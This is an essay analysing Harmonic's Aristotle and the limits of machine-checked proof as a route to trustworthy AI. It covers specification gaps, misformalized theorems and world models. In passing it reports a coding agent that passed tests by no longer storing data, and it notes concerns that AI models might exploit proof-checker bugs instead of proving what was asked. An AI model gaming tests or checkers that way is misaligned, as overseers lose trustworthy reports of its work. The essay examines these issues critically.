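# Limits and criticisms of Tudor Achim's case for formal verification as a route to trustworthy AI

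## What Achim claims for machine-checked proof

Tudor Achim is the chief executive of Harmonic, an AI company in Palo Alto, California. He started it in 2023 with Vlad Tenev, who also runs the stock-trading firm Robinhood. Harmonic's main product is Aristotle, an AI system that writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In 2025 Aristotle reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Since October 2026 Harmonic has also sold it as a tool for checking software and chip designs.

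Achim holds that machine-checked proof settles whether people can trust what an AI produces. If a machine has checked every step of a proof, it doesn't matter how unreliable the AI that found it was. The general method, formal verification, uses machine-checked logic to prove that a precisely stated claim holds, for example that a program has a given property on every input. The method is decades older than Harmonic, and few of its critics address Achim by name. The critics dispute whether the claim a computer checked is the one people meant, how much of the world can be described precisely enough to prove things about it, and whether correct mathematics makes an AI system safe.

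### How Lean checks a proof

Aristotle writes in Lean, a programming language for theorems and proofs as well as ordinary programs. The user first needs a formal statement, the exact claim to prove. Once the proof is written, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks it step by step.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, a February 2026 podcast interview with both founders, Achim explained proof checking with chess. A theorem is like the claim that you can get from one position on the board to another, and a proof is a list of moves. The kernel checks each move against the rule book, regardless of who chose it or why, and confirms that the last move reaches the target position.

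Achim's own example of a small proof starts from three assumptions: A is true, A implies B, and B implies C. The conclusion is that C is true. In Lean it looks like this:

```
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (a : A) (f : A → B) (g : B → C) : C :=
  g (f a)
```

The top line is the formal statement. It takes a proof of A, named `a`, a function `f` that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a function `g` that turns any proof of B into a proof of C. The conclusion, C, comes after the last colon. The bottom line is the proof. Applying `f` to `a` gives a proof of B, and applying `g` to that gives a proof of C. Lean would reject `g a`, because `g` takes a proof of B and `a` is a proof of A. In a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About…*, Achim explained the general rule that a function's input types are a theorem's assumptions, its output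 type is the theorem's conclusion, and a function that compiles shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

Suppose the author had wanted to know whether C implies A, and wrote this theorem by mistake. The kernel would still accept the proof, because it checks the proof only against the statement in the file. The author is responsible for choosing that statement.

Longer proofs also rely on axioms, which are assumptions that nobody proves. Achim counts three, on top of Lean's basic rules of deduction, and the little theorem above needs none of them. Propositional extensionality is the assumption that two statements are equal if each implies the other. Quotient soundness is the assumption that when objects are sorted into groups by some relation, related objects land in the same group. The axiom of choice lets one pick an element from any non-empty collection. Achim calls the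 axiom of choice uncontroversial, and most working mathematicians today would agree. Mathematicians once argued over it at length because it allows infinitely many picks with no rule for making them.

In practice, hardly anyone starts from the axioms. People build on Mathlib, a free library of mathematics that volunteers have proved in Lean. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives this library as the main reason to use Lean. When the host of the February interview asked Aristotle to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it cited the theorem in Mathlib.

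### An error-prone search with a strict checker

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and Lean's kernel does little to guide the search. Achim told Sequoia Capital that Lean shows whether a proof is correct but not whether a failed attempt came close. Aristotle therefore uses language models to make that judgement.

The version of Aristotle that took part in the Olympiad had three components. In the main one, a language model proposed the next steps of a proof and scored how promising they looked, while Monte Carlo tree search, also used in the Go program AlphaGo, put more effort into the better branches. Another language model worked informally, outside Lean, and suggested lemmas, the intermediate results used to build a longer proof. Achim says this component makes "enormous quantities of mistakes", and many of its suggestions are false or impossible to formalize. The third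 component, a geometry program, derived every conclusion it could from a diagram. Aristotle solved every problem except the sixth, which the systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also missed. Harmonic has since merged and rebuilt much of this design.

Because Lean checks the proof, a mistake wastes only some computing time. Lean rejects the bad step, and the system searches elsewhere. This is why Achim described hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods confidently, as "a key part of a reasoning system". A model has to be able to try things no human has written down, most of which will be wrong, and he sees little sense in trying to build a language model that never hallucinates. Lean's results also serve as training data. No human has to grade the proofs Lean accepts, so the system can practise on harder and harder problems.

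Harmonic's publicity has been less careful. A July 2025 press release said that the company's AI "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations". The biography printed with an undated keynote by Achim, *From Gold Medals to Guaranteed Reasoning*, repeats the claim about hallucinations and adds that the system reasons "through mathematics as opposed to language prediction". The press release can be defended if it refers to the system's final output, because Aristotle produces many false steps but the kernel stops them. The phrase about language prediction is harder to defend, because Achim said in the February interview that the tree search and the lemma writer are "actually all LLMs" (large language models), which work by predicting language.

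### Why length matters

Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that Harmonic began with a thought experiment in 2023, when AI models could do high-school mathematics, but poorly. He imagined someone asking a model ten years later to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The model would produce 100,000 pages, he said, and they would be useless, since they would probably contain a mistake and nobody could understand the argument anyway.

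Tenev made the same point about software. The coding company Cursor had used AI agents to write a web browser of about 1.5 million lines, and he asked who would read all that code and find the security holes. He did not want the time needed to validate work to grow in proportion to its complexity.

That claim is not strictly true of Lean, because the kernel checks every step and so its work grows with the proof. The human's work stays small, since a person has to read the formal statement but can leave the proof to the machine. Human attention is the scarce resource, so the argument survives the correction, and the alternatives look poor. Reading a sample of the pages is not enough, because one false step anywhere can invalidate a proof. Asking a second AI to review the first requires trusting the second AI.

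Achim made the boldest version of the claim when the host asked whether Harmonic studies the inner workings of its models. He replied that people often want interpretability, the ability to see how a model reaches its answers, as a stand-in for trustworthiness, meaning that a system does the right thing and follows the user's intent. Harmonic had chosen at the outset to have its AI reason in Lean, which he called "the most interpretable possible output". A reader who doubts a step can click through to the definition behind it, and from there to the foundations. Achim suggested that studying how the model thinks could wait. "We've solved the trustworthiness question upfront," he said, by focusing on formally verified output.

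That remark contains at least three claims, which need different evidence: that the proof is valid, that the answer is right, and that the AI is trustworthy.

The kernel checks that a proof is valid, meaning that each step follows from the rules and the axioms. For an answer to be right, the formal statement must also match the question somebody had in mind. Tenev granted this in the same interview, when he said that a checked proof makes human review unnecessary so long as there is no bug in the kernel or in "how you've set up the statement". Whether an AI is trustworthy depends on everything it does, including work that involves no proofs. When asked about safety, Tenev did not appeal to proof but said that the company was not very worried yet because Aristotle has so little contact with the outside world.

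Tenev likes to compare Aristotle to a calculator that one can talk to. A calculator gives the correct result for the keys someone pressed, even if they were the wrong keys, and nobody takes a correct sum as evidence that the calculator has good intentions. Similarly, Achim's argument is very strong on whether a proof is valid but weaker on whether it matches what the user intended, which is where he said trust was needed.

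### From mathematics to C and Verilog

Achim's claim was more modest in 2024, when he told Sequoia Capital that Harmonic cared about its results being "correct and useful to humans". He imagined a future in which engineers prove safety-critical software correct. Tenev was already bolder, expecting the vast majority of new software to be provably correct within five to ten years. He also expected engineers to work together more on specifications (formal statements of what a program must or must never do) than on code.

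Harmonic's first product was a phone app limited to mathematics, which The Decoder reported showed each solution next to its Lean code. The company's *Aristotle Learns to Code* then reported a score of 96.8% on a benchmark for verifying programs. By January 2026 Tenev was predicting, in a statement in Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026), that AI would write most software and hardware and that this work would be formally verified. Achim has tended to claim less. In February he limited the approach to problems that are "quantitative and logical in nature", and he was not sure about history essays, which Tenev would like to include.

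On October 27, 2026, Harmonic opened Aristotle to programs in C, the language of much low-level software, and to chip designs in Verilog. The product page, *Aristotle*, describes the process. A conventional compiler, with no AI in it, translates the customer's code into Lean. The customer states a property, either as an assertion in the code or in plain English. In the page's example, which uses a file named after the 2014 Heartbleed security bug, the property is that a server's response is never longer than the request. Aristotle then searches for a proof, and the kernel checks it. Aristotle reports each property as proved, with a list of the assumptions behind it; refuted, with an input that makes the code fail; or unresolved.

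This promise is more careful than the one Achim made in February, but it still has a weakness. Harmonic writes that a result "never rests on the AI being right", yet when the customer describes a property in plain English, the AI writes the theorem. The kernel checks the proof of that theorem but cannot check whether the theorem matches the customer's description.

In one early practical use, researchers with ties to General Atomics used Aristotle at DIII-D, a fusion laboratory in San Diego. According to EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026), they gave it a research paper and a 254-word prompt, and in four hours it rebuilt a piece of C code, wrote a Verilog counterpart, and proved that the two agree bit for bit. It also found several rare errors in Verilog that the laboratory was already using, which the researchers say could have taken days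 to find by hand. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* highlights another case, in which Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original.

Five days before the launch, Anthropic also reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Achim's comment on the launch was restrained, telling the press that mathematical verification is "a new way to identify defects and vulnerabilities".

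### The Riemann hypothesis, seven years early

The scenario in the founding thought experiment has since occurred, with another company's AI. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the statement and the proof were correct.

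They checked the statement and the proof separately. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Dozens of people compiled the proof's code, and several different checkers went through it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on the three axioms Achim lists. One independently written kernel checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

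Achim was right about certainty, and sooner than he had guessed. In February he also said that his second prediction, that formal output makes mathematics "digestible for humans", had already come true. The Riemann proof fits that claim poorly. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts it at about 60,000 pages, with no paper in ordinary prose, and describes mathematicians struggling to understand it. A reader can look up any definition in its 17 million lines of code and still not know why the theorem is true. Alpöge has admitted that most of the length is probably unnecessary, so a tidier Lean proof might be easier to follow.

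Trusting the kernel also took more work in 2026 than Achim's picture of a rule book suggests. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in the Lean kernel and in rival checkers, and that people began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving what it had been asked to prove. Breitner has not seen one try this without instructions to do so. The remedy was to run several checkers on the same proof, including a new one, con-leche, that comes with its own formal proof that it cannot accept a false result. (That proof assumes standard set theory.)

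Achim also said in February that the debate between formal and informal mathematics was settled. His claim gained a good deal of support in September, when an Anthropic model produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) recounts. But when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, only around 45% came with any Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since had to retract three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. The retractions support Achim's case for checking proofs, but they also show that much AI mathematics is still released unchecked.

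Achim does not seem to have commented publicly on the Riemann proof. It was an unusually favorable test of his argument in one respect, because mathematicians had agreed for generations on what the hypothesis says, and experts had stated it in Lean before Alpöge's proof existed. A company that wants a proof about code written last week has no agreed formal statement to start from.

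## Does the proved statement say what was meant?

A proof guarantees only its formal statement, which may differ from what people meant. This specification problem affects every use of formal verification, not just Harmonic's. Harmonic encountered it in November 2025 with Erdős problem 124, a question about whole numbers that takes only a few lines to state.

### Two versions of one problem

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In number 124, Erdős asked whether, for certain sets of bases, every large number is a sum of powers of those bases, with each power of each base used at most once. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, for instance, 100 = 81 + 3 + 16, where 81 and 3 are powers of 3 and 16 is a power of 4.

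Erdős asked the question in two forms. In the easier one, 3 ≤ d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ are integers with

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The claim is that every sufficiently large integer n equals a₁ + a₂ + … + aᵣ, where each aᵢ is either zero or a sum of distinct powers of dᵢ (1, dᵢ, dᵢ², and so on).

The harder form fixes a number k ≥ 1 and allows only the powers from dᵢᵏ upwards. It also requires the bases to have no common factor above 1, because if every base were a multiple of 3, for example, every sum would be too. This version comes from Burr, Erdös and colleagues (1996), *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*.

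The two look almost alike, but the easier one counts 1 as a power of every base, which makes it quick to solve. Brown's criterion, a result from 1961, applies to a list of positive integers in order of size. If the list starts with 1, and each later term is at most one more than the sum of all the terms before it, then every positive integer is a sum of terms from the list. This is because if sums of the terms so far give every number up to their total, S, then including a new term x, no bigger than S + 1, gives every number up to S + x.

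For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list runs 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. If x is the next term, then the first power of 3 not yet listed, 3ᵐ, is at least x. The powers of 3 before it add up to (3ᵐ − 1)/2, which is therefore at least (x − 1)/2. Likewise, the powers of 4 contribute at least (x − 1)/3 and the powers of 7 at least (x − 1)/6. Since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1, the terms before x add up to at least x − 1, as Brown's criterion requires. The argument works for any bases that meet the condition, and it covers every positive integer, not only the large ones.

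Now take k = 1, which removes the three 1s. The list starts at 3, and the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 6 can't be formed from it. The same calculation guarantees a total of only x − 4, three short of what the criterion requires. The claim about large numbers may still be true, but this proof fails.

Aristotle proved the easier version of the problem. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in a public collection of conjectures written in Lean, has a separate formal statement for each version. It credits the proof of the easier one to Boris Alexeev, using Aristotle, and in May 2026 it still listed the harder one as a conjecture.

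### Three hours on a chat server

Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) opened in the Lean community's chat on the morning of November 30, 2025, with the message that Aristotle had proved the problem "all by itself". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, replied within the hour. He wrote that before everyone went crazy, somebody who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm that the formal statement was right, and somebody had to check that the literature did not already contain a solution. He suspected an issue with DeepMind's version of the statement. If both checks succeeded, he would consider the result a very rare event.

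Bloom answered about three hours after the thread began. He said the proof was correct, and so was the formalization, because Erdős had asked this exact question in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. But the question in the original paper was the harder one, and Aristotle's proof appeared to have no bearing on it. Bloom thought the solved version was about as hard as a mathematics competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. He had not tried it himself before posting it on his site.

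Bloom also suggested that Erdős may have had the harder problem in mind in 1997 and miswrote it. He called this pure speculation and gave a reason to doubt it. The 1996 paper did not mention the easy argument either, so perhaps its four authors had overlooked it.

So both the Lean proof and the translation into Lean were correct. If there was a slip, Erdős made it in the English wording, decades before Harmonic existed. Improving the translator won't solve this problem, because a system can translate a sentence perfectly and still prove something other than what its author wanted.

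The episode did little harm, because the problem was public and had a curator who knew its history. The proof was also suspiciously short. Buzzard remarked on its length, and another participant, James Hanson, guessed that someone had written the statement down wrong. Joseph Myers suggested running an AI on all of DeepMind's collection and reporting the misformalized statements it found along with its successes. That is a good use for a prover, since a surprisingly easy proof often means that the statement is too weak, but it requires a reader who knows roughly how hard the proof should have been.

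### A reply of the right length

Software rarely has someone like Bloom. The example property on Harmonic's product page, that a server's response is never longer than the request, is sensible. In the Heartbleed bug, an attacker sent a short message labelled as a long one, and the server didn't check the length, so it sent back the message together with whatever was next to it in memory. A proof of Harmonic's property would have ruled that out.

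But consider this invented server, which should send each request back unchanged:

```
size_t reply(const char *request, size_t n, char *response) {
    memcpy(response, private_keys, n);   /* should copy request */
    return n;
}
```

The function copies `n` bytes of the server's private keys into the response and returns the length `n`. The response is exactly as long as the request, so the property holds for every input and the kernel would accept a proof of it. A check for illegal memory access would not catch the leak either, provided the block of keys is at least `n` bytes long. A server that always returned an empty response would also pass.

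A better specification would require the response to have length `n` and each of its bytes to equal the matching byte of the request. Both bad servers fail that test. The difficulty is in noticing that length was only part of what the specification's writer cared about, since the better version is hardly longer than the first.

Ordinary testing has the same weakness. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, retells a story from the computer scientist Ion Stoica about a coding agent that made a simple database six times faster by no longer storing data. The test values followed a pattern, so the program could calculate each answer instead. Formal verification would have ruled this out if somebody had specified that a read returns the last value written, because a proof of that covers every value a user might store. But the requirements didn't mention storing what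 users supplied, and formal verification would not have required anyone to add it.

### What Harmonic answers

Harmonic does not deny this. Tenev's caveat was that the kernel or the setup of the statement could have bugs. Both are parts of what engineers call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. The other parts are the axioms and, for software, the mathematical model of the machine that runs it.

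Kernel errors have the best remedy, which is to run several independent checkers, because a bug would have to affect all of them in the same way to go unnoticed. Running more checkers on the theorem about the server's response would not show whether it says what was meant, because they only test whether the proof establishes the theorem as written.

The product helps customers check that the statement says what they meant in several ways. Customers who write assertions in their code bypass the AI translator, which removes one possible source of mistranslation. When Aristotle refutes a property, a surprising counterexample often exposes a badly worded requirement. Jonathan Ko, a verification engineer at the chip company Tensordyne, says in a testimonial on the same page that Aristotle also compares the company's written specifications with its designs and flags ambiguities. This partly addresses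 the real difficulty, because engineers may not have decided what they meant where a specification is ambiguous.

The list of assumptions that comes with each proved property is useful too, because a reader can notice a condition that should not be there. But the list won't include a requirement that nobody thought of, and in the server example nothing on it would look odd. These features show the user where the gap lies between what was proved and what was meant, and they narrow it without closing it. Harmonic, however, also promises on the page that Aristotle "finds what your code must get right", which would leave the AI to choose the properties as well as prove them. A busy team might gladly accept that offer and never read the theorems.

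### How often the translation fails

The fullest recent statement of the objection is *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026). Tolmach and Klaus write for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification and has an interest in concluding that customers still need experts. The company's *AI is making software harder to secure* recommends writing specifications to counter AI-driven attacks and calls this "exactly the work" the company has done for years. *The proof is in the spec* was a response to an Anthropic engineer rather than to Harmonic. The engineer, Boris Cherny, had asked Claude to model a software kit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes out of it.

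Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck, and that errors there can go unnoticed. The model may not match the program, and the specification may not match the intention. For example, before anyone can prove that a queue used by several parts of a program at once is correct, somebody has to decide whether "correct" means that items leave in the order they arrived, that no part of the program ever blocks another, or merely that no memory gets corrupted. They also have to decide whether a request for memory can fail.

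Harmonic is better placed to show that its model matches the program than most of the systems Tolmach and Klaus describe. Tolmach and Klaus want a mechanical translation from code to model, and Harmonic has one for C and Verilog. They would also like a proof that the translator is correct, or at least independent testing of it. Harmonic calls its compiler deterministic, which is a weaker property because a deterministic compiler can make the same mistake every time.

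The figures are poor for specifications written by autoformalization, in which an AI translates ordinary language into formal statements. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If Lean accepted all the faithful ones, about a third of the accepted statements differed in meaning from the original.

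An example from another benchmark, FaithformBench, shows how this happens. The researchers gave a translation model called Kimina a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) Kimina's theorem contained this line:

```
(x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes `x` a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the theorem is true and Lean will accept a proof of it. If `x` were a real number, the assumption would be possible and the theorem would be false. Every specially trained translator in the study made silent changes of this kind, and the ones that did best on correct statements made them most often.

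Specifications for programs are no more reliable. When AI models wrote specifications in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, some of the specifications omitted conditions on the input, some accepted wrong outputs and some rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures. On SysMoBench, which tests how well models describe existing distributed systems in the specification language TLA+, leading models scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When asked to describe one such system, Claude more or less reproduced the textbook version of the algorithm. Its specification passed every check but had little to do with the actual program.

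None of these tests measured Aristotle, and Harmonic's product page gives no error rate for its plain-English step. A newer or more careful system may well do better. A prover can also catch some of the errors. Kimina's mistake can be caught by trying to prove a contradiction from the assumptions alone; if that succeeds, the theorem applies to nothing. No similar check exists for the invented server, whose theorem is meaningful but too weak.

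### Signal's 26,000 trusted lines

Two weeks after Harmonic's launch, Google DeepMind published the most ambitious attempt so far to handle specification carefully. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the reference code for the messaging service Signal. An AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

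The team proved properties of the compiled machine code rather than the source code, so readers don't have to trust the compiler, but they still have to trust a mathematical description of AArch64, the instruction set of the processors in most phones. The properties include forward secrecy, meaning that someone who steals today's keys cannot read old messages, and post-compromise security, meaning that a conversation becomes safe again some time after a break-in.

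The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to trust. That ratio of 250 to 1 is strong evidence for Achim's central idea that people don't need to review the proof, which in this case was too long for anyone to review. But 26,000 lines would fill some 500 printed pages, in a language few programmers read, and a mistake in them could make the security guarantee false even if every proof is valid.

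The guarantee is also narrower than the headline suggests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the team verified a small test program linked to libsignal, covering one-to-one conversations, and left out key generation. If a phone chose predictable keys, an attacker could read its messages and all the theorems would still hold. The main proofs also assume that the underlying encryption is sound and that the attacker has no quantum computer, though a separate, more idealized proof covers quantum attacks on the opening handshake.

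The team tested the specification itself by putting two historical bugs back into the program. Machine-checked proofs showed that each version broke a security theorem, so the specification was strong enough to exclude two mistakes that programmers had made. The server example would have failed such a test, because its only theorem still holds when the request is replaced with private keys. Two bugs is a small sample, but the method is sound and anyone selling verified software could copy it.

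### Where the work goes

Other recent projects also suggest, as Tolmach and Klaus do, that the human work now lies in getting statements and definitions right. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labor went into these, over dozens of rounds of review. Verifying a full cryptographic protocol can require auditing a thousand lines of Lean. The company still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand, and easier still once Claude laid out the Lean code beside the English.

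*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that its system, CryptoProver, verified a widely used cryptographic library in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The library's own developers reported five months of work by three people. The comparison somewhat favours CryptoProver, because it started with a trusted library of mathematical facts and with contracts, which are formal promises about what each public function in the cryptographic library does. CryptoProver wrote the specifications of the internal functions itself. Of all the specifications, people need to check only the contracts, because the internal ones are just steps towards proving them, and a wrong one would make the proof fail.

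That is good news for Harmonic and fits Tenev's 2024 forecast about specifications. He and Runtime Verification therefore agree on the direction, though they would differ over how much is left to do. Achim's remark that Harmonic had solved trustworthiness "upfront" makes sense only if the remaining layer is small and people get it right.

Both conditions are measurable. One could give Aristotle several hundred plain-English properties of programs with known bugs, and have independent experts judge each theorem it writes before they see whether it found a proof. They would count how many results marked "proved" rest on a theorem that lets a known bug through, and compare that with the count when engineers write the theorems themselves. One could also measure how much time people spend reviewing statements as programs grow from thousands of lines to millions. If those hours stay nearly flat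 and the error rate falls below the engineers' own, the specification problem will be manageable for Aristotle's users. If the hours grow in step with the code, then however good the proofs are, Tenev's aim of separating the work of validation from the complexity of what it validates will have failed.

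## Which real tasks can be stated formally?

Specifications are easier to write for C code than for most things, because what they describe is exact. A program's input is a string of bytes, and a manual defines what the processor does with each instruction, but there is no such manual for a history essay or a human cell.

Harmonic's founders disagree about which problems Aristotle could eventually handle. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that the ultimate boundary is any problem where people can agree on what counts as "a valid sequence of reasoning steps", but by the end of the same answer he had limited it to "quantitative and logical" problems, a much narrower set. Tenev went further, and thought it conceivable that Aristotle would one day read the news, turn it into axioms and check facts against them.

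### Supplying the axioms

The interview's host had asked Aristotle to prove that "all is love". It refused, on the grounds that this was a philosophical statement outside Lean's scope. Tenev said the first version would have built a theory around the request and returned "a correct proof that it's probably true". Harmonic added the restriction to steer customers towards work that Aristotle does well.

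Getting Lean to accept such a proof is easy, as this invented version shows:

```
axiom Thing : Type
axiom IsLove : Thing → Prop
axiom premise : ∀ x : Thing, IsLove x

theorem all_is_love : ∀ x : Thing, IsLove x := premise
```

The first two lines introduce things and the property of being love, without defining either. The third assumes that everything has the property, and the theorem repeats the third line. The assumption would be less obvious in a cleverer version, but that version would still have to assume something about love that Lean can't check.

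So almost anything can be stated formally if someone supplies the axioms. The important questions are whether the axioms are true and how anyone could find out. Tenev also wanted to know when he could next see a total solar eclipse from within 50 miles of Palo Alto. The premises for that problem describe the motions of the earth and moon, and astronomers have tested them for centuries, so a correct deduction gives a reliable date. With the news, the axioms would be whatever reporters had written. A prover could usefully show that two reports contradict each other, but it couldn't determine which was false.

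Achim conceded much the same about physics. He expects AI to produce consistent theories of everything by 2030, including perhaps five that unite quantum mechanics with general relativity. People would then have to build particle colliders to find out which one is right. "AI is not omniscient," he said. He was talking about fundamental physics, but the point also applies to a proof that a pump is safe. The proof depends on a world model, a mathematical description of the pump's surroundings, and only measurement can show whether that description is accurate.

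### Every input under 64 MB

Programs are the easiest case to state formally, because a program interacts mostly with other programs and a processor. The largest test so far is a study Anthropic published in October 2026 with the verification company Theorem.

Anthropic's no-crash proofs started from fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, and each test enters a library at a chosen point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned the expected outcome of these tests into theorems about the compiled programs: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, and the kernel of Rocq,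 a proof checker similar to Lean, accepted them for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. Fuzzing could never test every such input, since there are about 10²⁴¹ possible inputs of 100 bytes alone.

Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that a program of 18,000 processor instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

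The theorems describe a simplified machine with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical version of Linux, running one single-threaded program with all its libraries built in. OpenNET notes that this excludes problems with multithreading, libraries loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware. Some of these limits may be temporary. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a whole Linux process on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers, which is harder to model than RISC-V.

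The choice of property is a more lasting limit. "Doesn't crash" means the same thing for a video decoder as for an XML reader, so nobody had to work out what each of the 123 libraries is for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with the bugs this approach misses, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a photo app can show a private album to a stranger without crashing.

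Proofs can go further where somebody has already written the rules down. In the October study, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format. Python was harder because it has no precise written definition. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) says that in practice "Python" means whatever CPython, the standard program for running it, does. Andrews and Zhang had Claude copy CPython into Lean one function at a time and test each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. By November they had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of the whole, and had 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways to crash Python or corrupt its memory.

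That method is a good way to build a trustworthy world model because the real CPython is available to test the copy against. If the copy is wrong, a few thousand tests will probably show it, and they take very little time or computing power. Few things outside a computer can be tested so easily.

Even in software, a formal model can leave something out. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs to run. The proof had assumed that the runtime was correct.

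In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that exact descriptions also get harder to write as software gets closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which "there is no mathematical formula". Keles is optimistic about formal verification in general and cites Harmonic's work on C and hardware as a sign of the field's economic value. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved, as Harmonic's product already does.

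### A pump and a plasma

Achim's example of a control system was an autopilot, and he asked whether any sequence of inputs would make it unstable. The answer depends on both the autopilot's code and how the aircraft responds to it.

The fusion exercise at DIII-D dealt only with code. Aristotle proved the C and Verilog versions of the algorithm equivalent, so engineers can work on it in C and know that the hardware design will do the same thing. The proof doesn't need to mention the plasma, the superheated gas in which fusion happens. If the C program is wrong about the plasma, the hardware will be wrong in the same way.

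Lean can also express the physics. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) formalizes a result about the equilibrium states of equations for charged plasma. Google's Gemini found the proof, Claude translated it into Lean, and Aristotle proved 111 of the lemmas. One mathematician supervised the work for ten days and wrote no code. The work cost $200, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle to putting plasma physics into Lean. But the theorem is about the equations, and only measurements can show how closely a particular reactor follows them.

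A hypothetical water tank shows how the code and the physics combine. The tank holds 10 units. Once a minute, a controller reads the level and runs a pump if the level is below 8.

```
def step (level : Nat) : Nat :=
  if level < 8 then level + 2 else level - 1

theorem no_overflow (level : Nat) (h : level ≤ 9) : step level ≤ 9 := by
  unfold step
  split <;> omega
```

The test `level < 8` is the controller's program. The world model is that the pump adds two units a minute (`+ 2`) and that one unit drains each minute when the pump is off (`- 1`). The theorem is that if the level is at most 9, it is still at most 9 a minute later, so a tank that starts at or below 9 never overflows.

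Suppose a technician installs a stronger pump that adds four units a minute. From a level of 7, the water would reach 11 and spill over. The theorem is still true of the old pump, but it doesn't apply to the new one.

Engineers deal with this by measuring the pump and leaving a margin. If the model allowed the pump to add any amount up to three units, the level could reach 10 but never pass it, and the guarantee would still hold if the estimate were moderately wrong. This works well when somebody knows how wrong the estimate could be.

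### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal, called guaranteed safe AI, needs a world model, a safety specification defining which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification within that model. For the tank, these would be the pump's arithmetic, the rule against overflowing, and Lean. The guarantee can also be a probability, such as a limit on the yearly chance of an accident.

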